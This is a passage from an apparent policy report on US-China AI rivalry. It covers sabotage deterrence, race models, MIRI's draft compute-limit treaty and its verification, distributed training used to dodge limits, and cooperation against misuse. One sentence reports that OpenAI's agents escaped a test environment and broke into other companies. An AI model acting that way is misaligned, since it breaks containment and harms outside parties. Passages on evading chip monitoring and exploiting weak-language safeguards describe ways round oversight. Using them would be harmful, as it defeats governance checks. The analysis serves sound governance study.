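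Inspections would help, but they may be hard to obtain. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, points out that the reasoning is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win access for inspectors, but without inspectors they may not know when to carry out the threat. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggested that states could agree to keep their chips in a few large sites even when they no longer needed to. This would keep both sides vulnerable to sabotage, but only if they declared all their chips.

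Hendrycks and Khoja say their deterrence system does not depend on knowing who carried out an act of sabotage, because the risk of sabotage deters a project whoever is responsible. But the victim will still look for someone to blame, and cheaper hacking tools increase the number of suspects and so the chance of retaliating against the wrong one.

Deterrence is simpler with few players, because each pair of rivals needs a shared understanding of what would provoke an attack. Two rivals need one such understanding, five need ten, and twenty need 190. Some newcomers might also have more reason to attack than to compete. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks Russia may be more inclined than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has no other way to keep up.

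Cheap development makes deterrence less necessary in one respect, because a country that expects to match its rival within months, or to steal the rival's model, has little reason to risk a war over the rival's lead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into a huge advantage.

Sabotage might also fail. The MIRI essay notes that the Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have damaged. In the war games Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a delay is useful, because a state that insists on racing would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions.

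Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then resort to sabotage and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it delays American AI development by at least six months. The figures are personal judgements, but they show that such a delay depends on all three events happening.

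Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, worry more about what happens if deterrence fails. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side might start a war on ambiguous evidence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence, as an alternative to racing that would slow both sides, but acknowledges that it risks military escalation.

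Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while keeping up in AI and preparing society for attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, proposes making the AI industry itself more resilient. These plans hold up better as the number of capable actors grows, because stronger defences help against any attacker. But they conflict directly with the sabotage proposal, because dispersed and protected data centres are harder to attack. Such data centres are also harder for a rival to inspect.

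### Races with more than two entrants

Most of this debate assumes two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated in two countries, but that justification gradually weakens as AI development gets cheaper.

Formal models with more entrants go back at least to work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in 2016, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises. In their model, any number of teams each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team that cuts safety is more likely to win, but the winner avoids disaster only with a probability equal to its level of safety. Each team's cuts encourage the others to cut too. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model also found that teams may take more risks when they know too much about each other's progress. Transparency can help two governments keep a deal,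 but it may make a race between them more dangerous if they have no deal.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies companies rather than states. In the paper, several laboratories decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each wants to be first, but a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin them all. If there are three equal laboratories, each takes into account only about a third of the danger that faster development across the industry creates, and with ten that share would fall to a tenth.

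In Gan's main scenario, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If one rule set the same pace for all three, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. Adding laboratories gives each a stronger reason to hurry. They may still slow down somewhat if each newcomer adds its own risk, but the total risk rises in the cases Gan calculated.

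Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and 75% from another group's scenario, and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The model is therefore better evidence about the direction of these effects than about their size.

A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. The same is probably true of two governments that restrain themselves while several others do not. Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its discoveries at once, all would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. But the model counts only loss of control over AI as a catastrophe, not deliberate misuse. In practice, publication that slowed a race between leaders would also give their methods to everyone else.

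### What outsiders do to a two-party limit

Suppose the United States and China agree on a limit and both keep it. Outside the agreement are *n* countries or groups that could break the limit, each with an independent 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^*n*

| Capable outsiders | Chance that at least one breaks the limit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
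| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

If the 5% applies to each year, twenty outsiders have about a 95% chance of producing at least one breach within three years.

A breach could leave both powers worse off than if they had raced, because they would have held back while someone else did not. If that outcome has a utility of 2, compared with 7.07 for an unbroken deal and 5 for a race at parity, the deal is better than racing only while the chance of a breach is below about 41%. This means the deal is worthwhile with at most ten outsiders. With twenty, its expected utility is 3.8, so the two governments would be better off racing even if they trusted each other completely.

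By the same calculation, both powers have a reason to stop the spread. If they could cut each outsider's chance of breaking the limit from 5% to 1%, the chance that at least one of twenty outsiders breaks it would fall from 64% to 18%, and the deal's expected utility would rise to 6.1. Both powers would gain equally, even if they distrust each other on everything else. A bilateral limit and nonproliferation therefore depend on each other, since a limit that outsiders soon break is worth little to either power.

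The comparison makes racing look somewhat better than it is, because a race between the leaders also produces the methods and models that outsiders copy. The outsiders' chances are also not fully independent. If all twenty depend on the same stolen or published model, either all of them may gain the ability or none may. The chance of any breach is then closer to 5% than to 64%, but a breach would involve twenty actors instead of one.

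The number of capable outsiders also depends on what the two powers limit. Almost all developers near the frontier are American or Chinese, so few outsiders could undermine a limit on the most advanced training runs today. But once both powers stop at a fixed level, others can start to catch up. If they stopped at an ability that cost $1 billion to train, a developer with $10 million could afford it after about four years with costs falling 3-fold annually, or two years with costs falling 10-fold. The pause might lengthen those times, because followers learn from the leaders' research and train on their models' outputs.

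## A draft treaty that limits training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by four researchers at MIRI, is one of the most detailed proposals for a binding limit on AI. Its draft treaty would ban large training runs worldwide, with the United States and China in charge. The ban works only while dangerous models take a lot of compute to train. That amount falls every year, so the draft also restricts research that reduces the compute needed. This restriction is the most controversial part of the draft and one of the hardest to verify.

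The drafters want to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until researchers know how to build such a system safely, possibly for decades, and the drafters acknowledge that no government is ready to agree to this. But a milder limit on training would need many of the same mechanisms, so the draft is a useful test case even for readers who think the drafters exaggerate the danger.

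### The limits and the reasons for them

The treaty sorts training runs by size.

| Training compute | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Sixteen H100 chips could do this in about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in advance, and it may use only listed methods | The s1 model's training was at least 400 times too small to fall in this band |
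| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | DeepSeek's V3 took about three times this much |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned | About a thirtieth of V3's training |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so their draft treaty limits training compute, a rough substitute that inspectors can measure. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar choice in 1974, when they capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues set their limit below the compute used to train the best models of 2025, to leave a margin for better training methods.

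The treaty would let people keep using existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The cap on further training is meant to stop people from greatly improving these models, but it would not stop cheap distillation. The treaty would also do little about hacking abilities that open-weight models already have.

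The owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to place it in a declared data centre. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. This is meant to let inspectors see what the chips are doing and to make training on the remaining, unmonitored chips too slow to be useful. Concentrating the chips also makes them easier for other countries to disable if a government breaks the treaty.

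Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the special memory these processors need. Normally only members could buy chips, which would give countries a reason to join. The treaty would also allow a cap on yearly production, so that no member could stockpile enough chips to withdraw and race ahead.

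An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the treaty. Both would have to agree to every new measure, and each could veto decisions by the technical staff. The drafters chose these two countries because they lead in AI and could get most other countries to join. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

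For that reason, the treaty also covers countries that never sign it. Members could respond to a dangerous project with sanctions, then with cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. They would have to announce what they were targeting and what would make them stop. This resembles the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, but with agreed rules. But the rules would bind only members, and an outsider with nuclear weapons might treat a strike on its data centre as an act of war.

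### How falling costs erode the limit

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and training might use 40% of that. Sixteen of them, the most that the treaty leaves unmonitored, can therefore perform

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

in a year. Suppose an ability takes *C* FLOP to train with today's methods, and progress cuts that amount *r*-fold a year. Sixteen chips can train it within a year once *C*/*r*^*t* has fallen to 2 × 10²³, which takes

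*t* = ln(*C* / (2 × 10²³)) / ln *r*

years.

| Compute the ability needs today | Wait at 3-fold a year | Wait at 10-fold a year | Wait at 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |

The training run would then take another year. But the drafters assume that a cheater would use faster 8-bit arithmetic and keep the chips busier. That would more than double the compute available each year. The wait for an ability that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train would fall to 2.7 years if progress is 3-fold a year, or 1.3 years if it is 10-fold.

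Algorithmic progress also weakens the limit inside monitored data centres. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then after three years a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as good as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is more than GPT-4 took.

The two governments could lower the limits, but they could not keep doing so for long. If the compute needed for a given ability fell 3-fold a year, keeping that ability out of reach would mean cutting the limit from 16 chips to five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. If it fell 10-fold a year, the limit would have to drop to fewer than two chips after the first year. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

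### Limits on research

The treaty would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to train outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. An international office would decide which work may continue under supervision and which is banned. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

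These limits could gain a lot of time even if they were only partly effective. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) assumes, after corresponding with the drafters, that training efficiency would still improve 1.5-fold a year under the treaty. At that rate, it would take 9.6 years before 16 chips could train a model with an ability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today, compared with 3.6 years if efficiency improved 3-fold a year. At the 3-fold rate, halving the number of permitted chips would add only about seven and a half months.

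The most serious practical objection is that the treaty would be hard to enforce. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The treaty would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. A secret project would still face obstacles, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the field. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this speculative.

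AI systems that can do AI research would make the ban much harder to enforce. Inspectors can interview a scientist, and colleagues notice when a well-known researcher disappears into a government laboratory. Copies of a model running on a few hidden chips would attract no such attention.

One objection to the treaty is that it would restrict freedom by making it illegal to teach or publish parts of computer science, and by having governments question researchers and track where they work. There is a precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment they are created. The courts have not settled whether this violates free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues reply to the objection that without a treaty, superintelligence might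 leave between one and ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. This reply will not satisfy anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off. Scher and colleagues also warn that governments could use the monitoring for political repression. The draft relies on each member country to police its own researchers, even where courts cannot restrain the police.

A long halt would also delay any benefits from future models. The drafters list lost benefits among the treaty's drawbacks, along with the loss of America's lead and damage to industry and financial markets. Their exceptions for medicine and other specific uses reduce the loss, but permitted research would be hard to separate from restricted research. A method that trains a medical model with less compute would probably work for a chatbot too, so the research office would have to ban some useful work or allow some dangerous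 work.

### Training spread across many sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data, so a developer could divide one run among distant sites connected by the internet. If each site stayed below the treaty's limit, none would have to register. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this compute structuring, a name that recalls the practice of splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a report. If a developer rents the chips from several cloud companies, no company sees the whole run, so they would have to share information to detect it.

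So far, such runs are small compared with frontier runs. As of May 2026, the largest that Rahman found in published research produced a model with 72.7 billion weights and used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about half the treaty's limit, a sixth of the compute used to train V3, and less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

Rahman estimates that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about three times as much over ordinary internet connections as in a single data centre. Hardware worth $1.6 million could exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP without any cluster being registered. Exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which EU law requires safety evaluations, would take $31 million, and exceeding 10²⁶, the level in a Californian law, would take $3.8 billion. The largest of these runs would produce a model no better than one trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a normal data centre. Distributed training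 is therefore much more useful for evading a low limit than for reaching the frontier cheaply.

These figures are extrapolations from experiments on models up to 300 times smaller. They assume that the cheat has enough good training data and up to two years to finish. In today's conditions, a two-year run would make no sense, because someone who started later with better chips, better methods and more money would finish first. The longest worthwhile run lasts roughly

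1 / (*g*_hardware + *g*_methods + *g*_spending)

years, where each *g* is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. With current growth of 1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold, this comes to about four and a half months. Rahman calculates that the treaty would stretch it to about two years by slowing all three. Success in slowing the field would thus give a patient cheat more time, though it would also give colleagues more time to report the project.

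*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a broader objection by Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computers. This is a good argument against promising to stop every banned run, but it is weaker against a treaty that aims to make the largest runs expensive and risky, because those runs still need thousands of specialised chips.

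Rahman thinks capping internet speeds or monitoring traffic would be easy to evade, and that a chip registry would work better because distributed training needs more chips in total than training in one place. Rahman also recommends encouraging whistleblowers and limiting the memory of unregistered clusters. The draft treaty now includes a memory limit. It would also ban research into distributed training, but Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups still publish such research.

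### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheat who defeated one would still have to defeat the others. Three of the layers are security features built into chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and spying. The paper covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas the draft treaty would require inspectors to find clusters of 17 chips.

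| Method | Readiness | Value when small clusters are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and tracking production | Possible now with physical access | Good for new chips, poor for old ones already in hiding |
| Checking chips' location remotely | Not yet secure against governments | Good if nearly all chips have the feature |
| Monitoring what chips do | Mostly untested | Only at declared sites |
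| Inspections | Possible now | Only if inspectors know where to go |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Ready, but of uncertain effectiveness | Good while secret projects need many people |

**Chip counts.** Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings, since distributed training makes any one building less important. The difficulty is finding undeclared chips. According to Scher and colleagues, a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Smuggling makes this worse, because even 750,000 chips, the low end of the range implied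 by SemiAnalysis' smuggling figure, would be enough for almost 47,000 clusters of 16.

In a location check, a server sends a chip a coded question and times the signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. But anyone who extracts the chip's secret key could answer from somewhere else, and current chips may not protect the key against a government. If nearly all chips had a secure version of this check, it would work for small clusters as well as large ones, and a large group of chips that stopped answering would be suspicious.

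**Workload monitoring.** Inspectors also have to know whether declared chips are running permitted models or training a banned one. In compute accounting, the operator logs all jobs, and inspectors rerun a sample of them on computers that both sides trust. Inspectors then check that the unexplained chip time is too little to train a banned model.

Verifying compliance takes great precision. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can confirm 99% of their work. The remaining 1% comes to about 72,000 chip-hours a month, enough for 10²³ FLOP. Within ten months, the operator could train a model at the treaty's limit without exceeding the inspectors' margin of error. If training became three times as efficient each year, inspectors would have to cut that margin by two-thirds each year to rule out the training of an equally capable model.

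Scher and Thiergart also suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips. Training a model requires much more communication between chips than running one, so slow connections would prevent training but still allow models to run. Advances in distributed training weaken this method because they reduce the communication that training needs.

Most of these tools are not ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one promising device, a secure processor attached to existing chips, in less than two years. In 2026 Barnett found that monitoring tools still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Until then, inspectors could rely on physical access, or the owners could switch off chips that nobody can monitor.

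The treaty would station inspectors at declared sites and allow short-notice visits to suspicious ones. A government would have to open a site within 24 hours, but would face at most 20 such visits a year. Twenty visits might be enough to check a few suspected data centres, but not thousands of small clusters.

The rules also have a serious weakness, because the Executive Council must approve each short-notice visit by consensus. China or the United States could therefore block a visit on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse such a visit, though no member has ever requested one. A veto would at least look suspicious, and each country would still have its own intelligence services.

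Whistleblowers, interviews and spying do not depend on the size of a cluster, so cheaper training weakens them least. Scher recommends rewards for informants and asylum for them and their families. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

These methods work better when more people know the secret. If each member of a hidden project has a 2% chance of exposing it each year, a project with 50 members has a 64% chance of being exposed within a year, while one with five members has only a 10% chance. In the earlier example of two equal rivals, a deal held if each had about an even chance of catching the other in time. A 50-person project is likely enough to be exposed to meet that standard, but a five-person project is not. A secret project needs fewer people as AI development methods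 improve, and may need hardly any once AI can do the research.

### How governments could lose the option of restraint

Governments that don't want a treaty today might want one later. Barnett, who helped write the draft, lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder or impossible and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
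|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips | Owners learning to defeat monitoring |
| Training limits | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer | Distributed training; failure of research limits | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive and spread by itself | | |
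| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; a more divided world | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; lack of enforcement |

The five developments in the first column concern knowledge or software, which people can copy but cannot reliably destroy. Governments can collect chips, at great expense, but they cannot make researchers forget a better training method. The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and some could prove wrong. For example, one company might keep a more efficient method secret for years.

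The developments also make each other worse, because untracked chips are more dangerous when training is cheap. If someone trained a model that could do AI research, governments would have to monitor everyone able to run it, not just those able to train a large model.

Barnett argues for acting early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. The first steps he proposes are much milder than a halt. Governments would track chips, require companies to report dangerous abilities, and exchange information with rivals about large data centres. They would also encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, so that the chips stay in fewer places. Barnett wants to keep chipmaking concentrated too, but current export controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry.

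### Changing or leaving the treaty

A fixed limit on training compute becomes looser every year as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, after five years the same amount of compute will achieve what would take 243 times as much today. If it improves 10-fold a year, the figure is 100,000 times. Unless the research limits work very well, the treaty needs a quick way to lower its thresholds.

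In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could change the training limit and the cluster limit immediately, but the old limits would return after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to the change. Either government could therefore get a weaker treaty by withholding its agreement. The draft does not include a schedule that would prevent this by lowering the limits automatically unless both governments stopped it. It does require a review conference every three years, but in that time 16 chips could become nearly enough to train a model with abilities that once took 10²⁵ FLOP.

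The treaty has no end date. A member could leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, which is the usual wording in arms control. It would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it would still face attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. The terms that would discourage governments from leaving might also discourage them from joining. The US Senate seems very unlikely to accept a treaty that would require America to give up or disable its data centres before withdrawing.

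In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) suggests easier terms. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. They could also leave with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months. If an outsider started building one, members would have time to respond before it was finished.

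The two proposals differ because they take different views of countries outside the treaty. Finke assumes that some countries will stay out and that nobody can reliably stop them, so members need to be able to leave quickly. Scher and colleagues rely on members to prevent outsiders from building dangerous systems, by force if necessary. Falling costs strengthen Finke's case, because more outsiders will be able to compete and fewer will need a data centre large enough to attack. But a short notice period also helps a member that wants to prepare in secret and then leave.

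Finke examined eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most let members withdraw instead. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. A fixed end date has a different problem, because AI companies that expected the limits to expire could spend the final year preparing for a burst of training.

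### The request to prepare for a slowdown

In 2026, people inside the AI companies began asking for much more modest measures. In June, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said developers might "have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt.

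A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

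The statement sets no compute limit and does not call for a slowdown now, as the blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This helps explain how it could attract executives from rival companies. A company that slows down alone loses ground, but it can safely support tools that would slow everyone.

A short slowdown would need largely the same tools as the draft treaty, because a government has to be able to monitor training before it can slow it. But it would be much easier to maintain than a halt lasting decades. Over six months, a fixed compute limit would weaken by a factor of only 1.7 if progress were 3-fold a year, and by a factor of 3.2 if it were 10-fold. Inspectors could also concentrate on the few companies at the frontier, whose data centres are too large to hide.

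Even a short slowdown would need China's cooperation. The proposal is to reach the full agreement in stages, starting with joint declarations and secure lines of communication. The United States and China have begun to take such steps, but they have not agreed to the next ones in the plan, which are to share the locations of their data centres and announce large training runs in advance.

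## Joint and multilateral measures against wider spread

The United States and China each want an advantage over the other in AI, but neither wants terrorists or criminals to use AI against it. Four members of an unofficial dialogue, run since 2019 by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, considered how far the two countries could cooperate on that shared interest. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan made three proposals, and one American and two Chinese colleagues replied. They wrote before the 2026 summits and gave their own views, not their governments'.

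### Guidelines, warnings and emergency channels

Chan points out that anyone can pay several hundred dollars to use a model that solves Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level and programs better than nearly all humans. Chan worries about "malicious uplift", the extra ability such a model gives people who want to do harm. Biological weapons are the gravest example. AI could help a group without experts obtain materials, make a pathogen and plan how to spread it, steps that would otherwise be a major obstacle.

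Chan first wants the two governments to agree on which hacking, chemistry and biology requests AI models must refuse. Without common guidelines, attackers can pick the most permissive model from either country, which is called "safety arbitrage". Guidelines on refusals would work for models that people use through a company's servers, but would be much less effective for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals. For those models, the guidelines would have to cover what developers do before publication, such as testing for dangerous abilities, removing them or delaying the release.

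Attackers could also prompt a model in the language where its safeguards are weakest. A UN scientific panel warned in November 2026 that models can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). American and Chinese testers could easily miss such gaps, so even a two-country guideline would need help from other countries.

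Chan also wants the governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI, including what they asked for, how they behaved and who they might be. The two countries have shared such information to a limited degree against terrorism, cybercrime and drug trafficking. Chan's last proposal is to set up emergency channels, and the two governments have since agreed to create one for AI incidents. Chan would use the channel regularly between crises so that officials already know each other when a crisis occurs.

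### How a shared warning would work

A small group in a third country could ask an American chatbot for help making a toxin. The company's filters might flag the conversation, leading the company to close the account. The group could then open an account with a Chinese service the next day and start again more carefully, without either company seeing the whole plan.

If the governments shared information, the American company would report the account to an office in Washington. That office would send its counterpart in Beijing the group's email and IP addresses, its payment details and a description of its questions. The Chinese office would ask Chinese AI companies to search their records. A company that found a match could close the account and save the logs, and the two governments could alert the police where the group lives.

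The benefit comes from combining two weak signals. Suppose 10 million people use both services and ten of them are planning an attack. Each company's filter catches 90% of the planners but also flags one in 10,000 innocent users. The American list would then contain nine planners and about 1,000 innocent people, far too many to investigate closely. If the two filters' errors were independent, about eight planners would appear on both lists, and probably no innocent users.

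But the two filters' mistakes would not be independent, because a vaccine researcher is likely to set off both. If half of the innocent people on the American list also appeared on the Chinese one, the joint list would contain eight planners and 500 others. Sharing would still halve the work, but the police would need other evidence to find the planners.

The exchange could also miss a careful group, which would use a stolen card and a new address for each service. The governments might hold back the most useful details, because American companies use much the same checks to catch Chinese developers who distil their models. A full explanation of how a company identified an account would help those developers avoid detection.

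Either government could also add its political opponents to the list, as some governments have done with Interpol's wanted notices. American companies would probably refuse to hand over data about a Chinese dissident whom Beijing called a terrorist. A narrow exchange, limited for instance to attempts to make biological or chemical weapons, would reduce this problem.

A group that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and runs it on its own computers avoids the warning system entirely, because it has no account to report. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found misuse of open-weight models especially hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. Shared warnings would still catch careless groups and those that want the best closed models, but would catch fewer as open models improve.

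### Three replies to Chan

Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports the proposals but doubts that anyone could verify limits on AI or biology as reliably as limits on nuclear weapons. Laboratories and computers don't need the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier. He sees more promise in checks outside AI, such as screening users of advanced DNA-making tools. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. These checks work equally well whichever AI model helped write the order, but less well once customers can make DNA on their own machines.

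O'Hanlon thinks even good technical measures will probably fail unless the major powers act with a shared purpose. He therefore ends his essay with a deliberate provocation, urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence.

Qi Haotian, from the Chinese delegation, thinks cooperation is feasible on three conditions. It should deal with specific dangers, such as attacks on hospitals or the design of pathogens, and leave political values aside. It should begin with small steps, such as similar safeguards in both countries and technical exchanges between regulators. It should allow for economic development, especially in poorer countries.

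Qi would rather strengthen institutions and safeguards than impose "broad limitations on capability diffusion". Washington disagrees, and its chip controls are such a limitation. Qi argues that harm depends on the setting as well as the technology. An AI design tool is most dangerous where laboratories have weak oversight and materials cross borders easily, so helping the countries with the weakest oversight also protects everyone else.

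Zheng Lefeng, also from the Chinese delegation, replies that two countries are not enough, because attackers will use whatever system has the weakest rules. Zheng wants Washington and Beijing to resume their official talks, agree on a few "red lines", and then promote them through the UN. The talks have since resumed, but the governments have not agreed on any red lines for misuse by private groups.

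According to Zheng, cooperation is easier when it aims to keep dangerous abilities from private groups rather than to restrain either country's own AI. An agreement with that aim would not cover other governments. None of the four essays proposes a limit on what a third country may build, although a few capable outsiders could make a limit between the two leaders worthless.

### What Washington and Moscow did about nuclear weapons

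The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against nuclear proliferation while building thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, they presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature the next year. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The two countries then joined five other exporters in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common conditions for selling nuclear technology.

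In August 1977 the Soviet Union even shared intelligence with the United States, warning that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed the preparations, and pressure from several governments persuaded South Africa to abandon the site. This is the best precedent for Chan's information-sharing, but the United States could check the Soviet tip by photographing the site. A tip about a suspicious AI account would be much harder to check.

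Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members, including the nuclear powers, promise to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith.

| Part of the bargain | Why it works for nuclear weapons | How much carries over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers do not pass weapons on | They can guard and count warheads | Only for weights that a developer keeps secret |
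| Other states do not acquire them | A bomb needs roughly 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, both hard to make | Little, because training gets cheaper every year and copying costs nothing |
| Inspectors check peaceful facilities | They can measure and seal nuclear material | Large data centres only |
| Members get peaceful technology | Suppliers can sell reactors and fuel under inspection | Well, because a supplier can sell the use of a model and keep the weights |
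| Members negotiate towards disarmament | It persuaded other states that the inequality was temporary | Possibly, if the leaders limited their own most capable models |

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, but many countries also relied on an ally's nuclear protection or decided that a bomb would cost too much. A country that forgoes a strong AI model makes no such saving, because it also loses the model's uses in medicine, business and administration.

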